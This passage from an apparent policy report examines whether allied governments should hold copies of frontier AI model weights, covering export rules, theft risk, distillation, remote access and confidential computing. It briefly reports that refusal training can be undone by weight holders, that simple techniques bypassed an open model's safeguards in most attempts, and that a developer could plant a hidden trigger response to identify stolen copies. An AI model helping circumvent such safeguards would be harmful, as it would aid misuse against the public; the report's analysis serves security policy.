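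A close ally can therefore tighten its laws within a year or so when the reward is large enough, but it is less certain that this makes its secrets harder to steal. The Australian supplier that lost F-35 data had left default passwords on its systems, and a law against unauthorised exports would not have changed them. Australia also delayed the new penalties until March 2025, six months after the exemption began. The United States kept some of its most sensitive technologies out of the exemption, which suggests that it did not consider the reforms sufficient for every technology.

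AUKUS also had one supplier that set the test and could refuse to share until the others passed it, an advantage that an AI alliance might lack. If members set the rules by consensus, as NATO does, they can't adopt a rule stricter than the most reluctant member will accept. A government that would have to rebuild a data centre or dismiss staff to comply has a reason to hold out for a milder rule.

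Once a member is in, the others can enforce the rules only by threatening to withhold something. Allies are reluctant to expel one another, and NATO's founding treaty has no procedure for doing so. But in July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system that might have helped Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the F-35's parts, and moving that work elsewhere cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The United States could keep the aircraft out of Turkey because the jets built for Turkey were still on American soil. A government expelled after receiving a frontier model would keep its copy and lose access only to later models.

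### The American rule on weights stored abroad

For a few months, American regulations contained entry conditions specifically for model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, introduced the first export controls on weights. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the controls initially applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open one.

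AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the full text of the rule, which required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. But organisations headquartered in the United States or 18 listed partners, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence almost anywhere outside countries under an American arms embargo. They had to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security requirements.

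One set of requirements covered the building and its general computer security. The site had to meet the standard that American agencies apply to their most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

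Another set of requirements covered the weights themselves. Custodians had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through every interface to them. An interface fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months could offer only narrow functions, such as answering questions. For a two-terabyte model, this restriction applied to any connection faster than about one megabit per second.

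The remaining set required custodians to screen everyone with unescorted access, exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and run a programme to detect disloyal employees. Such an exclusion would not have kept Khan out of the Dutch centrifuge laboratory, because Pakistan is not on the embargo list.

These conditions would have raised the minimum standard for copies abroad without necessarily improving the developer's own security. They applied to exports, so a developer did not have to meet them at an American site just because it also sent weights to an ally. They were also probably too weak to stop a leading state from stealing the weights, because the government standard they relied on is for unclassified systems and falls well short of what RAND asks for at SL5.

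The rule also put pressure on countries left off the list. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) notes that these included some NATO and European Union members, Israel and Singapore. Washington did not think these countries had yet adopted comparable controls on AI chips and computing power. Gibson Dunn expected the requirements to push them towards American security standards and technology.

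Nobody found out whether the pressure would work, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Most of the rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and custodians had until January 2026 to meet the storage requirements, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found that the Commerce Department had only begun to rescind the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. More than a year after the announcement, the department had still not formally repealed the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026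 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

An American company that wants to give weights to an allied government is now subject to general export law and any instructions the Commerce Department sends it directly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as releasing technology, which export law covers. The department can also write to a single company and require a licence for a particular model. It did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 for the Mythos and Fable models, and withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress the order had needed no review by other agencies.

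Letters like this can stop a transfer quickly, but they do little to make allies reform. Australia could rewrite its law because Congress had published the test Australia had to pass. An ally that wanted frontier weights today would have no comparable American standard to work towards, and a letter could block the transfer even after the ally had spent money preparing for it.

### Paying for protection together

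Some protections cost almost as much to design for one site as for ten. Suppose that designing tamper-resistant hardware for AI chips costs $500 million and installing it costs $50 million per site. Five governments working separately would spend a total of $2.75 billion, while five sharing one design would spend $750 million. A government that could not justify spending $550 million alone might agree to pay $150 million. RAND argued in 2024 that adequate protection for weights could require very large investments, starting immediately, so some of this work might happen only if governments share the bill.

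Free riding is a serious problem for this kind of spending because a hardware design that one member pays for is useful to all, whereas each member has to guard its own building. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, people shirked most when only the largest contribution counted, which is roughly the situation when any member could produce the design.

NATO's record on military budgets suggests that allies may be slow to respond to appeals for more spending. In 2014 only three members spent at least 2% of their national income on defence, and the rest promised to move towards that level within ten years. NATO expected all of them to reach it in 2025. Much of the increase came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so fear of Russia probably raised spending more than the promise did. An alliance could avoid some of this delay by collecting each member's share before it delivers anything.

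Security experts are harder to share than money. Few people know how to protect a frontier model from a leading intelligence service, and the developer employs some of them. If those employees spend half their time helping four ministries, the ministries may become safer while the developer becomes easier to steal from. A later RAND study of how the US government might promote better security at AI companies warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation. That concern might persuade members to accept weaker standards than they could afford.

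Allies could jointly pay for better hardware and let the developer install it at its own sites, without anyone holding another copy of the weights. Sharing the weights caused the improvement only if the allies would not have paid in exchange for something else, such as remote access or a vote on how the model is used.

### Inspectors and what they learn

NATO has the longest experience of setting common security rules for secrets that many governments hold. Each member appoints a national authority that protects NATO's classified information and vets the people who handle it. The rules set minimum standards, and NATO's Office of Security inspects how members apply them. Membership produced reforms in countries that joined after the Cold War, which had to create such authorities and pass laws on state secrets.

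Herman Simm, the official responsible for protecting NATO secrets when Estonia joined in 2004, was a Russian spy. He headed the defence ministry's security department, and Russian intelligence had recruited him in the 1990s. Estonia arrested him in 2008, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison the following year. Inspectors can check that a country has a registry, locked rooms and a vetting office, but they are much less likely to discover that the official in charge is a spy.

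Simm's case also shows why inspections can leak secrets. A person who checks how allies guard their information learns where it is and which protections are weak. Suppose five governments each hold a model, and each sends six inspectors to every other government's site. Twenty-four foreigners would then know each site's defences. A single joint team of six would reduce that number to six, but one spy on the team could learn about all five sites.

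Inspectors of AI facilities might learn how to build models as well as how to steal them. RAND notes that the methods behind AI progress are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's expertise. An inspector could probably check locks, staff records and limits on outgoing data without learning much about training. It would be harder to keep that knowledge from an engineer who checked the model's software for hidden ways to send data out.

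Mohamed ElBaradei, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), raised a similar question about nuclear fuel when he asked whether enrichment and reprocessing plants would be safer under several countries' control than under one's. An expert group convened by the agency argued in its February 2005 report that a multinational staff would put every participant under closer scrutiny by its partners, making it harder to divert material in secret. But the group also said that such plants carried risks of theft, secret parallel programmes and the spread of sensitive technology to people who should not have it.

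The group compared Urenco, whose partners shared centrifuge technology, with Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium in France. Eurodif's foreign investors helped pay for the plant and were entitled to some of the enriched uranium, but France kept the technology. This avoided a loss like the one Urenco suffered through Khan, but it left the investors dependent on France. Iran held an indirect 10% share and had lent a billion dollars for the plant, but after its 1979 revolution it spent more than a decade in dispute with France over money and deliveries.

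Inspections are less useful for model weights than for uranium. Inspectors can measure uranium and notice that some is missing, but a custodian that secretly copies a model still has the original. An inventory could not reveal the copying, so inspections would have to focus on whether anyone could take the weights out.

### Vetting and counter-intelligence

Governments can check a developer's job applicants against police and intelligence records, learn from intercepted messages which employees a foreign service is trying to recruit, and arrest that service's agents. A developer cannot lawfully or practically do these things itself, and is mostly limited to interviews, references and monitoring its own computers. Government help of this kind may be the most valuable available to a developer that has good engineers and faces a determined state.

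But a developer's own government can provide most of this without an alliance, and has good reason to. Allies add sources that one country lacks, as when a Soviet defector in Canada exposed the atomic spy Alan Nunn May. They may hold back their best information, because acting on a warning could reveal its source. None of this requires the ally to have a copy, since an intelligence service that learns of a plot to rob an American laboratory can warn the laboratory either way.

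Holding a copy would give an ally a stronger motive to help the developer prevent theft, since a theft would now harm the ally too. But if the ally's own site needed protection, its counter-intelligence officers would have one more place to watch. The developer would gain only if the ally's extra effort exceeded the effort spent guarding the new site.

### One project or several

Pooling could also reduce the number of custodians, if several countries or companies replaced their own projects with a joint one. The fullest published debate about this concerns companies. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask whether the West should merge its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They use "Western" mostly to mean American.

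Davidson and Hadshar see two security advantages in a merger. A single project has fewer security systems that could fail, and it would have more money and closer government protection than any one of several rivals. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also be large enough to give attackers more ways in. In the comments below their article, they give the example of a government replacing three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000. If every employee had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of stealing the weights, the risk from insiders would rise from 3.0% to 9.5%.

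The paper concludes that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but also give thieves more reason to try, and that the net effect is unclear. A merger would probably do more to keep out weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to try harder. The paper leans against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power.

One commenter objected that several projects could not be nearly as secure as one, because overall security "ends up being that of the weakest link". Another calculated that if a thief has a 50% chance of succeeding against a single project, three projects with the same chance each would give the thief an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if dividing the effort cut the thief's chance to 33% against each project, the chance of at least one success would still be 70%. To match the security of the single project, each of the three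 would have to reduce the thief's chance to about 21%.

The reply was that several projects need only be secure enough, given the danger, even if they are less secure than one would be. Davidson and Hadshar expected that the American government could provide SL4 security, and perhaps SL5, to between two and five projects. They gave no detailed reasons for that estimate and acknowledged that they are not security experts. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, so that part of the estimate depends on progress that had not happened when they made it.

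Holding every project to a high security standard addresses the concern if an attainable level of security makes theft very unlikely. If each project has a 0.1% yearly risk of theft, going from one project to five raises the total risk only to 0.5%, which an alliance might accept in return for other benefits. If the best attainable risk is 5% per project, five projects have a total risk of 22.6%, and assurances that each meets the standard would not help much.

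Another commenter argued that the incentive to steal depends on how capable the model is, however many projects exist, so a merged project would be better protected at any given level of capability. Davidson and Hadshar disagreed, because a government that merged its whole industry would signal how important it thought AI was, and China might respond by trying harder to steal the weights. The same could happen if several governments announced a treaty to guard one model together.

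This debate is about the number of projects, while the objection to sharing weights is about the number of governments holding them, and differences between the two cases affect which arguments carry over. One difference is that separate projects train different models, so a thief who robs the least secure project may get an inferior model. If several governments hold copies of the same model, a thief can get the best model by robbing any of them, which makes the weakest-link reply stronger in their case.

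The United States can also order all its companies to meet a standard, but it cannot order France or Japan to do so. Davidson and Hadshar note the related problem that a race between projects is harder to regulate across borders. Their estimate for two to five projects is therefore weak evidence of whether Washington could secure copies held by five governments.

A merger removes existing custodians, whereas handing out copies creates new ones. If three allies would otherwise have built frontier models, each with an independent 6% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 16.9%. A joint project could attract several times as many attacks as any one of theirs and still be safer than the three together. But few American allies have a frontier project to give up. For an ally without one, joining would reduce the risk only if membership stopped it from starting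 one later.

Even opponents of a merger may accept more custodians for the sake of balance. In the article's appendix, Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leading project sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. This would give thieves more places to steal from, but anyone who stole one of these copies would get a weaker model.

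Extending a project to rival powers as well as allies would change who has a motive to steal. One commenter hoped that most states capable of stealing the weights would join a global project and so have no reason to attack it. Another doubted that anyone could stop members from taking what they learned back to secret national projects. Allies pose a smaller version of that danger, since they compete commercially and sometimes spy on one another.

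### How much safer, and how soon

If custodians' failures are independent, each of five custodians must have about a fifth of the developer's original risk of theft to keep the combined risk from rising. If half of each custodian's risk comes from causes they all share, about a third is enough. In that case, if the developer's original risk was 2%, the developer and the four governments would each need to reach roughly 0.7%.

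The timing of sharing matters as much as the final level of security. Suppose the developer has a 2% yearly risk of theft, and four governments start at 10% each and halve their risk every year as they train staff and improve their buildings. By the fifth year, each government's risk is about 0.6%. The table shows the chance of at least one theft over the five years, depending on when the governments receive their copies and how much the alliance helps the developer. Without sharing, the developer's five-year risk is 9.6%.

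| Developer's yearly risk in the alliance | Governments get copies at once | Governments get copies after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no improvement) | 59.5% | 16.2% |
| 1% | 57.4% | 11.8% |
| 0.5% | 56.3% | 9.6% |

If the governments receive copies immediately, the risk of theft in the first year is about 36%, and later improvements can't undo a theft. Even a fourfold improvement in the developer's security hardly changes the total risk over five years. If the governments first spend three years improving their own security, the same fourfold improvement is enough to offset the risk their copies add. These figures are invented, but the order would matter whenever new members' security starts out much weaker than it ends up.

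Past reforms have taken from under a year to more than three years. Australia and Britain qualified for their exemption eight months after Congress set the test, though nearly three years after they had announced the partnership. The withdrawn American rule gave custodians a year to prepare. The two official smallpox centres each needed more than three years to build and test a safer laboratory. The SL5 standard aims to make that level of security attainable in 2028 or 2029. A government that started today could probably have new laws and vetting procedures in 2027, but might not have a facility able to withstand an attack by a leading state before the end of the decade.

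Attackers will improve too. If better AI tools doubled every custodian's risk each year, governments that would otherwise have halved theirs would make no progress. Members' security would need to improve faster than attacks do, and independent teams would have to keep testing members that had already passed.

A three-year delay would harm allies less if they could use the models in other ways while they prepared. They could start with a less capable model whose loss would do limited harm, and receive better ones as they passed harder tests. This would also preserve the supplier's influence, since each member would always have more to gain by keeping its security up. But a government that wanted its own copy because it feared being cut off would still have to trust the supplier throughout those years.

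## What a theft would add to the spread of dangerous capabilities

One theft is enough to end the custodians' control of a model, but the harm it adds depends on how much better the stolen copy is than what the thieves could get without stealing. The theft of an older or weaker model does limited harm, because the thieves could probably have found something similar elsewhere. Even with the newest models, a thief might instead pay to use one, train a rival model on its answers, or wait for a free model to catch up.

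Suppose a developer and four governments each have a 2% yearly risk of theft. If all five hold the newest model, the expected harm (the chance of theft multiplied by the harm it would add) is nearly five times what it would be if only the developer held it. If the governments instead hold an older model whose theft would do a tenth as much harm, the expected harm is about 1.4 times what it would be with the developer alone.

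### What stolen weights offer

Anyone can pay to use most frontier models, so a thief mainly gains what the developer withholds from customers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that controls access can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model, but permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI was writing about published models, but a thief can escape these safeguards in the same way.

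A thief can also retrain the model for a particular purpose. An intelligence service could train it on secret records of its own hacking operations, which it would never send to an American company. Retraining costs far less than building a comparable model from scratch.

Stolen weights can also help a rival build its next model. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post which Banerjee calls hastily written, argues that the most valuable target is a model the developer uses internally but has not released. If such a model made AI research five times as fast, a country that stole it could speed up its own research too. Apart from this use, Banerjee thinks a rival would learn little from the weights beyond the architecture, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents. The thief could then ask the model about those documents.

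Computing power limits these gains much more for some purposes than for others. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, a criminal group could run one copy of a two-terabyte model on eleven chips for about $24,000 a month. Some attacks need much less. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open model built a working attack on the Firefox browser with about $1,000 of computing power. A state that wanted thousands of copies working on AI research would need a large data centre, because 1,000 chips could run about 90 copies and 100,000 chips about 9,000.

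Selling access to the stolen model to the public would be hard for the same reason. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could match the prices of OpenAI, which has far more hardware and lower costs per customer.

A thief also needs engineers to divide the model among many chips and write any missing software. Stolen weights may come without the instructions and supporting software that developers of open models usually publish. But one skilled group could do the engineering and pass on the result, so later recipients would need less expertise.

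### How soon open models catch up

Stolen weights lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability to estimate how long open models take to match closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

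Other measures give somewhat longer delays. The research group Epoch AI found an average delay of four months for general ability between January and May 2026. For hacking, AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the October delay at six to seven months.

An open model can trail closed models by less in hacking than in general ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, compared an open model from June with earlier closed ones. The open model matched a closed model from February in hacking and one from December in overall ability.

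These delays start from the day a closed model became available to customers. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who stole a model three months before its release could therefore be nine months ahead of open models instead of six. Thieves are more likely to find an unreleased model at the developer than at a ministry that receives only finished ones.

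Suppose a new frontier model appears every three months, open models match each one six months after its release, and thieves strike at a random time. The newest model will be six weeks old on average, so a theft will give them an average lead of four and a half months. With one custodian at a 2% yearly risk of theft, the expected gain is about three days of early access per year. With four custodians at 2% and one at 15%, the expected gain is about 30 days. By comparison, everyone got unrestricted access to a given level of hacking ability two or three months sooner because of the narrowing that AISI measured, without any theft.

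An average of 30 days makes the risk look milder than it is, because most years would have no theft and in about one year in five thieves would get a lead of several months. If a group used that time to make a biological weapon, the later release of an equally capable open model would not undo the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. AISI warns that its figures for hacking do not apply to other abilities, so open models could lag by more or less in biology.

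The history of Claude Mythos Preview shows why a few months can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai could also build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to strengthen safety and had first given selected security partners controlled access.

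A theft adds most just after closed models have gained a dangerous ability that open ones lack. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, so defenders had a head start of more than four months. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in its first weeks and posted it online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA, that head start would have shrunk to a few weeks.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival with only remote access can acquire some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In a September 2026 advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese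 government probably knew about it.

The advisory describes resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and teams of developers who share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Distillation can be quick. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by the end of July.

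China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports the ministry's reply that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory offered no evidence. At least one of the advisory's claims needs qualifying. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but both came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have helped only with later versions.

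People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In one published example, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

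AsiaOne says that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A White House memorandum in April also said that distilled copies fall short of the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer always true, citing GLM 5.1's hacking ability. Both views can be correct, since a company that distils a model also does its own research and may overtake the original in one area.

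Stolen weights would help a company that can already distil American models less than they would help someone starting from nothing. But they would make distillation much easier. The American agencies advise developers to detect suspicious customers and subtly alter the answers those customers receive, and neither measure works against a thief running a private copy. A copy that produced 10,000 tokens a second would generate ten billion in less than twelve days.

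Stopping distillation could therefore make theft more attractive. If distillation is as important as the American official says, Chinese models would fall further behind without it, and the weights held by every custodian would become more valuable to a Chinese thief.

### Stealing research methods

Someone who wants to build frontier models, not just run one, may prefer to steal the developer's research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the "immediate, deployable capability" of stolen weights from the "generative advantage" of a method that a rival can use in one model after another. Their example is training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that had stolen this technique before it was published could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though it would not have gained a finished model.

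The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold drop each year. For a developer whose methods were a year out of date, stealing current ones would therefore be like tripling the number of chips it had for training.

Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because an important idea may fit into a few sentences. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The experts rated spying through people and other routes that do not involve hacking as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

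A criminal group would lack the chips, data and staff to train a frontier model, so it could do little with a stolen training method except sell it to a company or government that had them. Stolen methods therefore mostly help rival developers and the states behind them.

A ministry that only runs a finished model adds little to the risk that training methods will spread, because it doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. A joint research project adds much more, because engineers from every member country would learn the methods. Those engineers would still know them even if their government left the project and returned every copy of the weights.

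### Rival states and criminal groups

A rival state with large data centres gains most from the newest model. It may already have models only a few months behind, so an older one would be of little use. It also has reasons to keep a stolen model secret. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and help the state's other rivals. Offering the model as a service could also reveal the theft, because, as Banerjee points out, a developer could plant a hidden response in its model and use the phrase that triggers it to check whether a suspicious service was running a stolen copy.

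Criminals and terrorists do not need the best model if a lesser one can help them break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous virus. They may not have to steal it themselves, because an insider might sell it or an activist might post it online. If a state steals a model, others can also steal it from that state. Its scientists and contractors would have access to the files, and the original custodians could not inspect its security or warn it of a weakness.

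A weak custodian also helps one kind of thief more than the other. This table shows the yearly chance of theft when a developer alone holds the weights and when a poorly protected ministry holds them too. The chances are invented, and the combined figures assume that the two custodians' failures are independent.

| Thief | From the developer | From the ministry | From at least one | Added by the ministry |
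|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state, developer unable to keep it out | 80% | 90% | 98.0% | 18.0 points |
| Criminal group | 1% | 25% | 25.8% | 24.8 points |
| Rival state, after the developer improves its security | 5% | 90% | 90.5% | 85.5 points |

Giving the ministry a copy makes theft by the rival state about 1.2 times as likely and theft by the criminal group nearly 26 times as likely. The state could probably have stolen the weights from the developer anyway, whereas the criminals depend on finding a custodian with ordinary defences. Since developers do not yet claim to keep out determined states, the first two rows are closer to present conditions. For now, the strongest reason to exclude a weak custodian is to keep weights away from criminals and terrorists, especially while no open model can give them the same help.

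The last row shows how this could change. If a developer spent years and billions of dollars on defences that could stop a leading state, giving the same weights to a badly protected ministry would waste most of that effort. The better the developer's security becomes, the more important it is for an ally to match it before receiving a copy.

The British tests of hacking by AI suggest that AI might give criminals the hacking skills of a state operation for a few hundred dollars. If so, some custodians that now need to worry only about states would also have to worry about criminals. Criminals would still lack a state's spies, its power over suppliers and its ability to send people into a building.

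### Secure weights and the incentive to race

Some people worry that making weights harder to steal could encourage states to race to build the most capable AI. If the loser can soon steal the winner's model, winning brings only a brief advantage and losing does little lasting damage.

Let V be the value to a state of being the only one with the leading model, L the value of being without it while its rival has it, and S the value to each when both have it. If the loser steals the weights with probability t, the winner can expect (1 − t)V + tS and the loser (1 − t)L + tS. The difference between winning and losing is therefore

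(1 − t)(V − L)

If the chance of theft is 80%, winning the race matters a fifth as much as it would with perfect security. Cutting the chance to 5% makes winning matter almost five times as much as it does at 80%. By this reasoning, adding careless custodians would make theft more likely and so make the race less intense.

The calculation assumes that theft makes the two states equal, but the winner would still have its research methods, its staff and probably more chips, and could soon train a better model. The loser would need its own large programme to make full use of what it stole, so it would have reason to keep investing even if it expected the theft to succeed. The United States and China already compete intensely even though their developers' security is imperfect. Chen and Li quote the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if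 China wins at this".

Poor security can also make a race more dangerous. A developer with a safe six-month lead could spend three months testing a model before using it for further research. If it expected a rival to steal the model within weeks, it would have to assume the rival might skip the tests and overtake it. Two governments that agreed to slow down would face a similar problem if a third could steal either one's weights and continue development from there.

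Criminals and terrorists could also steal poorly guarded weights, and because they are not in the race, sharing its benefits would not calm them. A government that wanted its rival to fear losing less could keep the weights well guarded and offer the rival remote access or a share of the economic benefits by treaty.

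## Sharing a model without handing over a usable copy

Remote access would suit allies as well as rivals because it creates no new copy of the weights to steal. Sealed hosting and split custody could also let a government benefit from a model without receiving a usable copy. The first premise of the argument against sharing is that each participating government receives a usable copy, and this would no longer hold if any of these arrangements worked reliably. So far, each has a weakness that either leads allies to want their own copy or could let a determined holder obtain a usable one.

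### Accounts instead of copies

Developers already let millions of customers use their models without giving them the weights, so giving a few thousand officials the same access would hardly add to the ways a thief could reach the weights. A thief who steals an official's password can use the model only until the provider notices, as with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Giving governments dedicated links into a developer's internal systems would add more risk. If four governments each had a link that gave thieves a 1% yearly chance of reaching the weights, the developer's yearly risk of theft would rise from 2% to 5.9%. That is still below the 9.6% risk of at least one theft if five holders each kept a usable copy with a 2% yearly risk. The developer could avoid most of the increase by giving officials the same narrow question-and-answer connection that other customers get.

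Remote access doesn't improve the developer's own security. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), told *The Guardian* that AI companies' security would not prevent "an adversarial country from stealing the models". But giving an ally remote access at least doesn't create another copy for such a country to steal.

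### American decisions about allied access in 2026

A provider or its government can end remote access at any time. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US commerce secretary ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer.

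Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It then lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

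Switching to another American company might not have helped. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Using a data centre in the ally's own country would not have helped either, because the order applied to people based on their nationality, wherever they were. A government with a usable copy could have kept running it while the order was in force.

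The export controls do not seem to have been aimed at allies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration was acting on domestic cybersecurity concerns and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. On this account, officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. That offers allies little reassurance, since good relations with Washington would not protect them from a decision made for unrelated reasons.

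A second dispute directly involved Britain, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing leading companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. An American official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

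On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Butcher attributes the change to lobbying by Britain's AI minister. In December AISI published results from testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, which is consistent with the report because switching them off probably required OpenAI's help.

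The rules remained unclear even after the reversal. Two days later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its new framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Most allies also start from a weaker position than Britain. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Britain was one of only a few countries that could evaluate Mythos at first.

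Open models limit how much an ally loses when a provider cuts it off, because even the best American open model is only about six months behind closed models in general ability. Nobody could withdraw an open model already on a ministry's machines. An agreement guaranteeing six months' notice would give open models time to catch up with much of what the ally had been using, though a government that believed it faced an emergency might not honour the agreement.

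Unreliable access could also increase the number of custodians, because countries may build their own frontier models and then have new weights to guard. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the June order strengthened the case for countries to do this. It reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" in Britain. Leicht still considers access agreements and mutual dependence the best option, but argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States stays unpredictable, any reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own model. Leicht puts the cost of a joint project at roughly $500 billion over four years. Refusing to share copies may only delay the spread of custodians unless governments can rely on the access they get instead.

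### How sealed hosting works

Sealed hosting, which would let an ally keep its questions inside its own building, relies on confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or while it crosses a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap in five steps:

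1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted files to the ally.
2. The ally's machine starts up, and its chips record exactly which software has loaded.
3. The chips sign that record with secret keys that only genuine hardware should have.
4. The developer checks the signature and the record and, if both are correct, sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The chips decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's owner and its operating system cannot read.

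*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the protections in Nvidia's AI chips. Each chip has a built-in identifying key and runs only internal software that Nvidia has signed. The machine also needs a main processor from Intel or AMD with similar protections.

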